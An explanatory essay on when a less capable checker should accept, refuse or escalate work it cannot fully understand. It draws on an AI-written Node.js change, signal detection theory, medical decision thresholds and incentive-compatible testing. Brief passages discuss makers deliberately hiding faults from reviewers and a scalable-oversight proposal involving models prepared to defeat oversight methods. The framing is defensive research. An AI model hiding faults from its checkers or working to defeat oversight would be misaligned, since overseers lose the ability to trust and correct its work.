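# When a less capable checker should reject work it cannot fully understand

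## What it means for a checker to be outmatched

Important work is usually checked before anyone relies on it. Software developers review new code before adding it to a product, and a regulator examines a drug before doctors may prescribe it. The *maker*, which can be a person, a company or an AI system, wants the work accepted. The *checker*, which can be a person, a program or a public body, accepts or rejects it. A checker is *outmatched* if it could not have produced the work and cannot follow all of it. This happened occasionally long before AI, for instance with very long mathematical proofs, but it has become common now that AI systems write faster than people can read.

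On 22 January 2026, Matteo Collina, a member of the committee that steers Node.js, proposed adding a virtual file system to it. Node.js is a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, mostly on servers, and a virtual file system lets a program treat data in memory as if it were files on a disk. According to InfoQ's *NodeJS Proposes Built-In Virtual File System, Sparking Debate Over AI-Generated Contributions* (2026), the addition was about 19,000 lines across 100 files, and Collina had built it largely with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. In *Virtual File System for Node.js* (2026), posted under his GitHub name, mcollina, he disclosed that he had used the tool and wrote that he had reviewed all the changes himself. About half of the changed lines were tests, and the tests ran 92% of the new code, according to a coverage tool.

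Even if every test passes, a maintainer still has to decide whether to accept the code, and reading it takes a lot of work. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, on a study by the review-software vendor SmartBear, recommends reviewing at most 400 lines at a time and fewer than 500 lines an hour. At that pace, 19,000 lines would take at least 38 hours over at least 48 sittings. One of the first people to reply to Collina welcomed the idea and added that a change of this size would take some time to review.

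Passing the tests would also prove less than it seems to. In *Virtual File System Follow Ups*, another maintainer, jasnell, later rated two problems in the change as critical, and no test covered either one. Node.js can restrict which files a program may read, but in at least 96 places the new code returned virtual files before that permission check ran. The code also treated capital and small letters in file paths as different on Windows, which ignores case.

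### Three reasons for not understanding

The simplest reason a checker is outmatched is that the work is too long to check in the time available. Given months, several Node.js maintainers could presumably have written the virtual file system themselves, so they lacked only the time to check it. More time, more readers, or smaller pieces would solve this problem.

Many small submissions can overwhelm a checker as much as one enormous one. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI. The median AI-written change was 66 lines long, which takes about eight minutes to read at 500 lines an hour. But the number of changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of changes that any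 human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The company did not start undoing more of its changes afterwards, but He and colleagues point out that this measure misses many defects.

Extra time helps much less when a checker lacks the knowledge to see what is wrong. An operating system gives each open file a number, and Collina's code numbered its virtual files from 10,000 upwards to keep them apart from real ones. Two months after the change was posted, a commenter pointed out that Linux can also give real files numbers above 10,000, and suggested negative numbers instead. Another developer warned that some programs read a negative number as an error, and recommended setting a high bit in the number, which had worked reliably in the package manager Yarn. Collina adopted that method. Someone who did not know these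 things could have studied the original line all afternoon without seeing the problem. An expert can fill such a gap, but only if the checker notices it and someone has the expertise.

The maker may also be hiding something. Nothing suggests that Collina was, but the code would have been just as hard to read if he had been. A dishonest maker chooses where to put the fault, and will put it where a reader with the checker's time and expertise is unlikely to look. More hours and better experts therefore help less than they do against honest mistakes. The maker's own tests help even less, because an honest author left two critical problems untested by accident and a dishonest one could do so on purpose. Evidence that does not depend on trusting the maker is more useful. The checker can write its own tests, limit from outside what the code can do, or demand a *certificate*, which is evidence supplied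 with the work that a machine can check without understanding the work.

A single submission can present all three difficulties, and solving one may not solve the others. For example, an honest specialist with a free afternoon knows enough to review the virtual file system but is about 34 hours short of the time needed.

### Two errors, and what happens after a refusal

A checker can go wrong by rejecting good work (*false rejection*) or by accepting bad work (*false acceptance*). For example, it would be a false rejection to turn down a sound virtual file system, and a false acceptance to release one that lets programs bypass the permission check.

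Researchers use the standard terms for a checker's errors in opposite senses. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI models that check the work of other AI models, counts a refusal as the positive result, so a false positive is the refusal of good work. If a pass is counted as the positive result, a false positive is the acceptance of bad work. Statisticians define a "type I error" as rejecting a true null hypothesis (the default assumption under test), so its meaning also depends on the default. A type I error means approving a useless drug if the default is that the drug does not work, but it means throwing away a good batch of parts if the default is that the batch is fine.

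How much harm each error does depends partly on the *fallback*, which is what happens when the checker refuses. For Node.js, the fallback was to carry on without the feature. Users would still have lacked a virtual file system, for which they had set out requirements four years earlier, but nothing that already worked would have stopped working. If the work is a repair for a security hole that attackers are already using, the fallback is to leave the hole open. The harm from each error determines how sure a checker should be before it accepts.

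The checker's third option is *escalation*, which means passing an unclear case to a more reliable check that takes more time and resources. This is worthwhile only if the later check can reveal something the earlier one could not. A second reviewer with the same knowledge and the same amount of time adds little. Leaving a submission undecided in effect rejects it temporarily, because the fallback stays in place until someone decides.

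The virtual file system spent more than three months in that state. On 6 May Collina separated out a smaller part that did not touch the existing file functions, so reviewers could judge it without judging the rest. In *Node.js 26.4.0 (Current)*, du Hamel (2026) listed a minimal version among the changes released on 24 June. The delay seems to have helped. In the January design, any package that a program loaded could have placed virtual files over real ones, a problem that jasnell rated high. According to Node.js' *Virtual File System*, the documentation for version 26.14.0, virtual files now use reserved paths where no real file can exist, and the feature remains experimental and off by default.

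### Seeing better and doubting more

After accepting something bad, the people who run a project often resolve to be stricter. Signal detection theory shows why this may not make them better checkers. In this theory, each submission gives the checker an impression of how faulty it is. Bad work tends to look worse than good work, but the impressions overlap. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions made by bad and good work, measured in units of their spread. The *criterion*, written c, is how faulty a submission must look before the checker rejects it. In the convention of Chen and colleagues, a lower c means the checker rejects work more readily.

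If both sets of impressions follow normal curves of equal spread, these two numbers determine both error rates. The checker refuses a share Φ(d′/2 − c) of bad work and a share Φ(−d′/2 − c) of good work, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. The table shows the results for four imaginary checkers, each of which receives 1,000 submissions, 100 of them bad.

| Checker | d′ | c | Bad work refused | Good work refused | Total refusals |
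|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 2 | +0.5 | 69% | 7% | 129 |
| Neutral | 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% | 227 |
| Suspicious | 2 | −0.5 | 93% | 31% | 371 |
| More discerning | 3 | 0 | 93% | 7% | 153 |

The lenient, neutral and suspicious checkers are equally able to tell good work from bad. The suspicious checker rejects nearly three times as much work as the lenient one, and most of the additional rejections are of good work. The more discerning checker catches as much bad work as the suspicious one and rejects no more good work than the lenient one. Catching errors does not by itself prove skill, since a checker that rejects everything catches every error without examining the work.

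Real checkers can drift in the same way. Chen and colleagues found that five AI models, taken together, wrongly rejected 39% of correct recommendations, but 60% when a detailed account of the maker's steps was attached. Their sensitivity hardly changed. A single accuracy figure would have shown that the models had got worse, but not whether they needed greater sensitivity or a different criterion.

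More time, an expert and a certificate all work by raising sensitivity. Sensitivity can also fall without any change in the checker, if a sign that used to separate good work from bad stops doing so. *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) argues that this has happened to academic peer review. A long, polished manuscript used to signal months of effort, and reviewers took clear prose as a sign of clear thought. AI can now produce length and polish on demand. Kostakos does not measure the effect, but the mechanism is plausible, and it hurts outmatched checkers most because they rely most on such signs.

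The last column of the table also depends on the *base rate*, the proportion of good to bad work among the submissions. The neutral checker judges 84% of good work and 84% of bad work correctly. Yet 143 of its 227 refusals were of good work, because nine in ten submissions were good. If half of the submissions had been bad, it would have refused 500, and only 79 of those would have been good. Working out how often a checker's refusals are mistakes therefore requires the base rate as well as its error rates.

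### Where checking is easier than making

An outmatched checker has a chance because checking work is often easier than producing it. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number can be beyond a computer's ability, but confirming them takes one multiplication. Rejecting work is easier still, since one fault can be enough. The commenter who objected to the number 10,000 did not have to understand the other 19,000 lines. Accepting it is harder because the checker needs some assurance that no serious fault remains anywhere, including in the more than 164 places where Collina counted his code cutting into existing functions.

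The advantage of checking also depends on how long the work takes to make. In Platformatic's *why nodejs needs a virtual file system*, Collina wrote that a change of this kind would normally take months of full-time work. The 38 hours of reading is short by comparison. In Adventures in Nodeland's *The DCO Debate* (2026), he called the change a holiday side project done with Claude Code, and observed that AI moves the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing it. Reading the change still takes as long, so checking it now saves much less time compared with making it.

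A checker also needs something to check the work against. One Node.js developer remarked on the first day that the design seemed largely to overlook the requirements users had set out four years earlier. Tests written to fit the design would not have revealed this, so somebody had to remember that the requirements document existed.

There is some work that nobody can reliably check. Ansh, an AI safety researcher writing on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes tasks that people can do, tasks that they cannot do but whose results they can evaluate, and tasks that they can neither do nor evaluate. Ansh thinks these categories are not a scale of difficulty. Designing secure cryptographic protocols may be just as hard as research on AI safety, and people may be better at judging the protocols only because they have put more work into them. Ansh offers this example tentatively, admitting to knowing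 little about cryptography. If the example is right, what people can check depends partly on past effort, and they can learn to check more.

*Scalable oversight* is the study of how weaker people or models can supervise stronger models. Its methods strengthen the checker, often with help from the system being supervised. For example, two copies of a model argue against each other and a person judges the argument. Weak-to-strong generalisation leaves the checker weak and tries to train the strong model to learn the right lesson from imperfect labels. Ansh treats the two as answers to the same problem and would test both in two settings. In one, the model is not working against its overseers, and researchers compare its results with held-back correct answers. In the other, a hostile team prepares models that try to defeat the method. Ansh did not see how to gain much confidence in weak-to-strong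 methods in the hostile setting, but did not consider this fatal.

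## How sure to be before accepting

A short calculation turns the costs of the two errors into a rule for when to accept. Let H be the harm from accepting a piece of bad work and B the benefit lost by refusing a piece of good work, both measured against the fallback. Let p be the probability that the work is good. Accepting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)H. Refusing is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is pB. Accepting is cheaper if (1 − p)H < pB, which rearranges to

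p > H/(H + B).

The right-hand side is the *acceptance threshold*. It is 50% if the two mistakes are equally harmful, 90% if accepting bad work is nine times as harmful as rejecting good work, and 99% if it is 99 times as harmful.

Doctors have used this rule since 1975, when Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer described the probability of disease at which treating a patient is as good as not treating them. *The threshold model revisited* sets out their version, which compares the expected value of the two choices. In their version, B is how much better off a sick patient is with treatment than without it, and H is how much worse off a healthy patient is with it.

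An exam can use the same rule. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) propose telling a language model to answer a question only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.9 a wrong answer loses 9 points, so answering raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right is above 90%. Stating a threshold does not guarantee that a model will follow it. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), an earlier method meant to train models to follow stated thresholds failed to produce different behaviour for different thresholds.

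### What a check adds

The rule is easier to use with odds, meaning the number of good pieces of work for each bad one. The checker should accept if the odds exceed H/B. If 95% of the work submitted is good, the odds are 19, so a checker that has not looked at a piece of work should accept it if H/B is below 19.

If a check passes a share s of good work and a share f of bad work, then by Bayes' theorem, passing multiplies the odds that the work is good by s/f. With s = 0.9 and f = 0.3, 855 of the 950 good pieces in 1,000 submissions pass, as do 15 of the 50 bad ones. The odds for work that passes are 855 to 15, or 57 to 1, which is three times the original 19 to 1. The work that fails consists of 95 good pieces and 35 bad ones, so its odds are about 2.7 to 1.

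If H/B is 50, the checker should accept work that passes. With B set at 1, this policy produces a loss of 750 from bad work let in and 95 from good work turned away. The total of 845 is less than the loss of 950 from refusing everything. If H/B is 100, accepting work that passes produces a loss of 1,595, while refusing everything still produces a loss of 950. The checker should then refuse even work that has passed, because the check isn't reliable enough when bad work does that much harm. The checker can still believe that the work is good, which is 98% likely at odds of 57 to 1.

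A checker that forms a graded impression can also raise its threshold for passing work. Suppose only 70% of good work and 10% of bad work now pass. In the signal detection model, only the checker's criterion has moved, and its sensitivity, d′, is still about 1.8. Passing now multiplies the odds that the work is good by 7, to 133, so the checker can accept what passes even at H/B = 100. The total loss is 785, less than from refusing everything, although 285 good submissions are rejected. A fixed set of pass-or-fail software tests cannot be tightened this way, so somebody would have to write better tests.

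### What failing to understand shows

A checker's failure to understand a piece of work is also evidence about it, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often good work is just as hard to understand. Suppose the checker is initially 95% sure that a submission is good, which is odds of 19 to 1. If 40% of good work and 50% of bad work is beyond the checker, failing to understand the submission multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.5, which lowers them only to 15.2 to 1, a probability of about 94%. If 5% of good work and 50% of bad work is beyond the checker, the odds fall to 1.9 to 1, a probability of about 66%.

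The size of the virtual file system for Node.js was probably little reason to reject it, since any such feature takes thousands of lines whether or not it is well made. A correction to one spelling mistake that arrives as 300 lines of unreadable code is more suspicious, because hardly anyone with an honest correction would write it that way. The checker may feel equally lost in both cases. To tell them apart, it needs to know how often good work of that kind has been hard to follow in the past.

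Failing to understand the work may also stop the check from working. A reviewer who cannot follow a program may pass good and bad versions equally often, so that s equals f and passing leaves the odds unchanged. In the 40% and 50% case, a working check would have raised the odds from 15.2 to 45.6. At H/B = 30, the checker would have accepted the work with that check but must refuse it without one. It refuses mainly because it can no longer screen out bad work, even though this work is probably fine.

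The two effects call for different responses. A checker that has lost its protection can look for a substitute, such as a certificate, a reader who does understand the work, or limits on what the work can do. If the obscurity is itself a bad sign, a substitute will often not be enough. In the 5% and 50% case, even a working check would raise the odds only to 5.7. The checker should then ask why the work is so hard to follow and request a simpler version.

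Some researchers think that AI models should themselves withhold results they cannot explain well. Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, tested whether a model's confidence indicates how good its explanations are. They trained simple classifiers on five datasets and explained each prediction with a standard tool that lists how much each feature contributed. They scored how well confidence separated good explanations from poor ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Confidence scored 0.62 on synthetic breast cancer data. It scored 0.24 on recordings of sleeping and waking people, so the more confident predictions tended to have worse explanations. The researchers simulated the human part of the quality judgments, but the results are still a reason not to treat a poor explanation as a sign that the model is unsure. The better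 reason for withholding poorly explained results is that the user has lost a means of checking them.

### When to pay for a better check

So far the checker could only accept or reject work, but it can also escalate. The theory of escalation began with pattern-recognition machines. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for when such a machine should decline to decide. This literature calls declining "rejection", meaning that the machine passes the case to someone else, not that it refuses the work. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains that, in Chow's model, the machine should abstain when the expected loss from deciding exceeds the loss from abstaining.

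Suppose that the penalty is 1 for a wrong decision and 0.2 for abstaining. A machine answering a yes-or-no question should say yes if the probability of yes is above 80%, no if it is below 20%, and abstain in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the machine does not need the exact probability, only which of these ranges it falls in. For example, 88% and 96% lead to the same answer. This helps less capable checkers, which can seldom estimate probabilities precisely.

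In that example both kinds of wrong decision cost the same. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, give them separate costs. They study a cheap check that scores each answer from 0 to 1 and an expensive one, such as inspection by a person, whose verdict they treat as the truth. They assume that the cheap check is *calibrated*, so that 80% of the answers scoring 0.8 are right. If the expensive check costs 1, accepting a wrong answer costs a and refusing a right one costs b, then the expected costs for an answer with score w are:

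- a(1 − w) for accepting it
- bw for refusing it
- 1 for escalating it

The best policy chooses the option with the lowest expected loss for each answer. As the score rises, the expected loss from refusing rises linearly, the expected loss from accepting falls linearly, and the loss from escalating stays constant. Escalating can therefore be the best option only for scores in the middle. This gives the paper's two-threshold theorem: refuse below 1/b, accept above 1 − 1/a, and escalate in between. If 1/b is larger than 1 − 1/a, escalating is never the best option. The average loss under the best policy is E[min{1, a(1 − W), bW}], where W is the score of a randomly drawn answer and E is the average over all answers.

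Let K be the loss from running the reliable check, in the same units as H and B. The checker should escalate if p lies between K/B and 1 − K/H. In the running example, with B = 1 and H = 100, accepting a piece of work that has passed the first check has an expected loss of 1.72, and refusing it has an expected loss of 0.98. The checker should therefore refuse the work if no reliable check is available, but escalate if one is available and K is less than 0.98, which is almost the whole benefit of a good piece of work. Escalation can also be worthwhile at lower stakes. At H = 50, the checker would otherwise accept this work, with an expected loss of 0.86, so it should escalate if K is less than 0.86.

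Calibration alone does not make a cheap check useful. One that gave every submission a score of 0.95 would be perfectly calibrated in the running example, but its scores would not help distinguish good submissions from bad ones. A useful check's scores must also often be close to 0 or 1, a property Kiyani and colleagues call *sharpness*. The cheap check in the running example is not very sharp. If the reliable check costs 0.5 and H is 100, the checker should escalate any submission whose chance of being good is between 50% and 99.5%. That chance is 98% for work that passed the cheap check and 73% for work that failed, so all of it goes to the reliable check and the cheap check saves nothing. Escalating all 1,000 submissions costs 500, which is still less than the 950 for refusing them.

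Kiyani and colleagues also tested a two-threshold policy, using an algorithm that adjusts the thresholds as results come in. In one test, a language model filled in Sudoku puzzles one digit at a time. With the strong check at every step, it solved 44.2% of puzzles and used 5.32 strong checks per puzzle. With the two-threshold policy, it solved 43.1% and used 2.87, which is 46% fewer. With the weak check alone, it solved 33.6%. On the hardest set of math problems, where the weak check's scores were less decisive, the policy saved fewer strong checks and lost more accuracy. It reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8.

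An outmatched checker may have no check it can fully trust, but a fallible second check can still help, as it does in medicine. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes how Pauker and Kassirer replaced their single threshold with two for cases where the doctor can order an imperfect test. The doctor should rule the disease out without testing if its probability is below the lower threshold, and treat without testing if it is above the upper one. The accuracy of the test determines how far apart the thresholds are. In the running example, work that has passed the first check has odds of 57 and needs odds of 100. A second check that multiplied the odds by 1.8 would be enough, if it did not simply repeat the first check's mistakes.

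The reason a case is unclear also matters. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity from novelty. A case is ambiguous if the model cannot work out the right answer for cases of that kind, sometimes because the available information does not settle it. A case is novel if it is very unlike anything in the training data, which may be because someone constructed it to mislead the model. Ambiguous cases tend to get middling scores, so the two-threshold policy escalates them. Novel cases can get confident scores, but these mean little because nobody has tested the checker on anything similar. A checker should therefore escalate very unfamiliar work even if its score is high.

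### Whether to defer or refuse

Two simpler rules would avoid this arithmetic. One is to defer to whoever knows more. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) defends deference on philosophical grounds. He argues that a layman may be unable to do, judge or even understand an expert's research, yet have good reason to think the expert did it properly. Hardwig concludes that the layman "cannot rationally refuse to defer" to experts he acknowledges. The layman may raise objections, but only the experts can tell whether they are good ones. Likewise, Hardwig thinks a patient who receives conflicting diagnoses should not read up on the problem and make his own. Experts also depend on one another. Hardwig describes a physics article with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how a given number in it was obtained.

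Hardwig lets the layman refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. The layman also has nobody to defer to if he cannot identify the experts, and no way to choose between them if they disagree. The exception for experts with a stake applies to almost every maker, since makers want their work accepted. Hardwig is also writing about what to believe, but a checker has to decide whether to accept the work. At odds of 57 and H/B = 100, a checker can agree with the maker that the work is almost certainly good and still be right to refuse it.

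Hardwig holds that a layman's reasons for trusting an expert are not evidence for what the expert says. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects this but keeps Hardwig's point that experts rely on one another. Almassi's view fits the odds rule better, because it lets the maker's word count as another piece of evidence with its own s and f. That evidence is strong if the maker rarely vouches for bad work, but has no weight if the maker vouches for everything.

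Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice could judge this when two experts disagree. He considers five kinds of evidence:

- how well each expert answers the other's arguments
- how many other experts agree with each
- credentials and the assessments of other experts
- interests and biases
- track records

A quick and fluent reply may show mastery, but Goldman warns that it may also show only practice in debating, so it is weak evidence when the maker is very good at arguing. It is often easier to find out whether the maker has an interest in the outcome. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5% of those funded by drug companies did. Suppose both groups tested equally good drugs and the non-profit studies were always right.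 Company-funded studies would then have failed to reach unfavourable conclusions about at least 33 of every 38 bad drugs, and the lack of such a conclusion would multiply the odds that a drug was good by at most 1.15. Companies may have tested better drugs, in which case their studies would be stronger evidence than this.

Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it appears if they copy one another. Goldman argues that a second expert's agreement adds nothing if that expert would have been just as likely to agree if the first had been wrong. On this view, a thousand devoted followers of a guru add nothing to the guru's own opinion. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea, but objects that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that his formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption.

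Goldman suggests that track records may be a novice's best evidence. Few people can predict an eclipse, but anyone in the right place on the day can see whether the prediction was correct. Similarly, a checker that could not follow a program last year may know by now whether it failed. The maker's record then provides a base rate for its next submission, although unnoticed faults will make the record look too good.

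The opposite rule is to refuse any argument that one cannot assess. The blogger Scott Alexander defended a version of it in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), which he later reposted on Slate Star Codex. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky's unorthodox ancient history and found it obviously correct, then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He escaped this cycle by reading other unorthodox historians, who were nearly as convincing and contradicted one another. He reasoned that if false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, which is the case where s equals f in the odds rule, then being convinced is no evidence and he should keep his earlier opinion.

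Alexander applies this only to fields that he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments. In most matters he trusts his own reasoning. In ancient history he accepts what archaeology professors think, as Hardwig would recommend. He also admits that refusing has a drawback, because only people who still follow strange arguments can discover that a belief everyone holds is wrong.

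Hardwig and Alexander therefore agree that a layman should not rely on his own judgment of a difficult argument. That leaves a checker to compare the maker's base rate with the stakes. The table shows when each simple rule is right, assuming the check from the running example is available and takes no resources. Deferring means accepting work even if it fails the check, and refusing means rejecting it even if it passes.

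| Share of work that is good | Defer if H/B is below | Use the check if H/B is between | Refuse if H/B is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 143 | 143 and 2,997 | 2,997 |
| 95% | 2.7 | 2.7 and 57 | 57 |
| 50% | 0.14 | 0.14 and 3 | 3 |
| 1% | 0.001 | 0.001 and 0.03 | 0.03 |

It makes sense to defer to a maker who has an excellent record and whose mistakes are easy to repair. Unorthodox theories of ancient history presumably belong near the bottom of the table. If one in a hundred is right, a reader should reject even those that pass the check unless missing a true theory is at least 33 times as bad as believing a false one. Alexander recalls someone who complained that doctors ignore exciting new studies and then, almost immediately, that 50% to 90% of medical studies are wrong. At those rates, the odds that a new study is right are between 1:1 and 1:9, so a doctor with no other evidence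 should ignore it unless missing a real advance would be worse than adopting a false one.

These figures may not hold if makers change the mix of work they submit after learning the rule, as a maker with something to gain might.

### Unknown costs, enormous harms and bad fallbacks

One objection is that nobody knows H and B. Even in medicine, where the rule is half a century old, there is no agreed way to set the threshold, according to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*. The threshold also varies with how much weight each doctor and patient give to each risk.

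The checker needs only the ratio H/B, however, and often only a rough idea of it. If the odds for a piece of work are 57, someone who thinks H/B is between 5 and 30 can accept it without settling on a number. People's decisions also imply a ratio. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want to be nearly certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy. A checker that demands 90% certainty is acting as if H/B were 9, and writing that number down lets other people dispute it. If the plausible values of H/B fall on both sides of the odds, the rule cannot determine whether to accept the work, and a better estimate of H/B may help more than checking the work again.

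Another objection is that a large enough H makes the checker refuse everything. At H/B = 1,000,000 and a base rate of 95%, a check that passes 90% of good work would justify acceptance only if it passed no more than about one in 58,000 bad submissions. A human reviewer is unlikely to be that reliable, but a sound check could be, since by definition it passes no bad work. Limiting what the work can do also helps, because it reduces H. If restrictions on a program cut H/B from 100 to 40, the odds of 57 that were too low before become high enough.

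A checker can also get an enormous H by mistakenly using the worst harm anyone can imagine. H is the average harm of bad work, weighted by how likely each kind of fault is. If one bad submission in a thousand does harm of 10,000 and the rest do harm of 10, H is about 20. A checker that used 10,000 would be treating every bug as a catastrophe. The average still depends on the estimate of the rare case, however, and a maker or a critic can always describe a worse one. Philosophers call an extreme form of this problem Pascal's Mugging, in which someone makes an improbable claim about stakes so vast that they outweigh every ordinary consideration. Alexander has never heard a coherent argument against it, but he has also never met anyone who lives by its conclusion. The break-even rule does not solve this problem, but it does show which number determines the decision, so the checker can ask what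 evidence supports that number.

The fallback may also be harmful, which a checker will overlook if it thinks of refusal as the safe choice. The rule accounts for this harm because B is the difference between having good work and having the fallback. If attackers are already using a security hole, a working repair might be worth 20 rather than 1. With H at 100, H/B is then 5, and the checker should accept a repair with odds of 19 even before running any check. Similarly, according to the work on tuberculous meningitis, withholding treatment does more harm when the patient is severely ill, which lowers the probability at which a doctor should treat. If bad work would do no more harm than the fallback, H is zero and the checker should accept anything that has some chance of being good.

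A bad fallback also makes escalation more expensive. If each day without the repair costs 2, a one-day inspection with 0.5 in labour costs 2.5 in total. Accepting the repair at odds of 19 has an expected cost of 5, so the inspection is still worthwhile if it is reliable. If the inspection takes three days, it costs 6.5, which is more than accepting, so the checker should install the repair at once.

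## Allowing for a maker who chooses what to submit

The break-even rule treats the base rate as fixed. But a maker often knows how good its work is, and can find out how strict the check is before deciding whether to submit. Loosening the check can therefore attract bad work that was not worth submitting before, so the odds that justified loosening it no longer hold.

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with drug companies that know whether their own drugs work. A trial costs $10 million, and the regulator's test passes 80% of effective drugs and 5% of useless ones. If approval brings a profit of $100 million, a company with a useless drug can expect only $5 million from a trial, so it does not run one, and every approved drug works. If approval brings $1 billion, the same company can expect $50 million, so it runs the trial. If there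 are 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs are useless.

A regulator that studied only the $100 million market would never see a useless drug. It might conclude from the high base rate of useful drugs that the test was unnecessary, although the test was what kept makers from submitting useless ones.

### Making useless work unprofitable

Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, derived a threshold from this behaviour. The model has four steps:

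1. The regulator announces a test and commits itself to following the result.
2. A company that knows the quality of its product decides whether to pay for a trial.
3. The trial produces data that both sides can see.
4. The regulator approves or refuses the product as the test dictates.

The company pays the trial cost C whatever happens, and earns R if the regulator approves the product, even a useless one. If a useless product passes with probability f, the company expects to gain fR − C, which is a loss when f is below C/R. The regulator can therefore deter the company from submitting useless products by keeping f just below C/R.

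Suppose a trial costs 50 and approval brings in 333, so the cost is 15% of the payoff. If the test passes 20% of useless products, each one brings in 67 on average, which is more than the trial costs, and companies will submit as many as they can think of. If it passes 14%, each one brings in only 47 on average, so submitting them loses money. A company whose product works and passes 80% of the time can expect 266, so it will still apply.

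The harms H and B from the break-even rule do not affect this threshold, because bad work that is never submitted does no harm. Being stricter than C/R gains nothing in this model, because useless products are already no longer submitted and a stricter test would only fail more of the good ones.

In the lecture slides *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* (2017), Tetenov estimated the ratio at around 15% for an average Phase III trial, the last stage of testing before a drug goes to the regulator. The average trial cost $119.2 million. Tetenov used average research spending per approved drug, $802 million, in place of profit because an earlier study had found the two to be about equal. Dividing the trial cost by this figure gives 14.9%. However, drugs in the top tenth sell 5.5 times as much as the average, which lowers their ratio to 2.7%. A regulator that applied 15% to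 every drug would therefore encourage companies to submit useless candidates for the most lucrative markets.

Bates and colleagues are more cautious, because a bluffing company would choose a small, cheap trial. They assume that testing a drug costs $50 million and consider simplified versions of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules. If a drug must succeed in two trials, and a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of succeeding in each, a useless drug is worth testing only if approval would bring in more than $80 billion. If one success in two trials is enough, the figure drops to about $1 billion, which many ordinary drugs earn. The calculation leaves out lawsuits, damage to the company's reputation and insurers who refuse to pay for weak drugs, all of which discourage bluffing.

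### When submitting costs almost nothing

If C falls and R stays the same, the highest false-acceptance rate that still deters useless work falls in proportion. At a profit of 333, a submission cost of 5 requires a rate below 1.5%, and a cost of 0.05 requires a rate below 0.015%, or about one in 6,700 bad pieces accepted. At zero cost, only a sound check deters anyone. An unchanged check can therefore become too lenient as the submission cost falls, which may happen to code review now that AI writes changes cheaply.

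The checker can respond by making submission more expensive. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (Tetenov, 2014) gives an extreme case. Suppose good products earn more than useless ones, and companies know which kind they have. A regulator could then require each applicant to spend as much as a useless product would earn. Only companies with good products would pay, so the regulator could approve every application without looking at the data.

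A deposit that the maker loses only if the checker rejects the work is easier on honest makers than a fee. Suppose that submitting is otherwise free, acceptance is worth 333, and the check passes 5% of bad work and 90% of good work. Bad work then earns 16.7 on average, so a fee of 17 would deter it, but honest makers would pay the fee too. A deposit of 18 also deters bad work, because its maker loses the deposit 95% of the time, or 17.1 on average, while a maker of good work loses 1.8 on average. However, some honest makers cannot afford a deposit, and a checker that keeps the forfeited money has a reason to reject work.

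### Tying the reward to the evidence

To use Tetenov's threshold the regulator must know R, and companies usually know their markets better than regulators do. Bates and colleagues avoid this by replacing the yes-or-no decision with a licence to earn up to an amount that depends on the evidence. They measure evidence with an *e-value*, a number calculated from the data that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the product is useless. The cap on earnings is the trial cost times the e-value. After a $50 million trial, a company could earn up to $2 billion with an e-value of 40, or up to $15 million with an e-value of 0.3. The cap for a useless product averages at most $50 million, so a company cannot expect to profit from testing one.

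Before the trial, the company chooses any valid way to calculate the e-value. Bates and colleagues prove that a company whose product could earn at most R does best with an all-or-nothing bet that pays R if the product passes a test at level C/R. This is Tetenov's test, except that the company picks the level itself and the regulator doesn't need to know R. However, the method only works if the regulator can limit what the company earns, and the FDA does not cap profits.

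In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) let the company choose the size of its trial, and they also count the good products that companies never submit. Their regulator approves a product if its *p-value* is below a threshold. The p-value is the chance that a product no better than existing ones would have done at least as well in the trial. Hossain and colleagues prove that there is a critical threshold below which nobody submits a product that is worse than existing ones. Lowering the threshold further only loses good products, so the best threshold is never below the critical one, however much more the regulator minds accepting a bad product than losing a good one.

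A regulator that counts only refusals can wrongly conclude that loosening a test hurt good makers. When the test becomes easier, companies with slightly better products start to apply, and these products fail more often than the excellent ones already being submitted. The share of good applicants that fail can therefore rise even though more good products reach the market.

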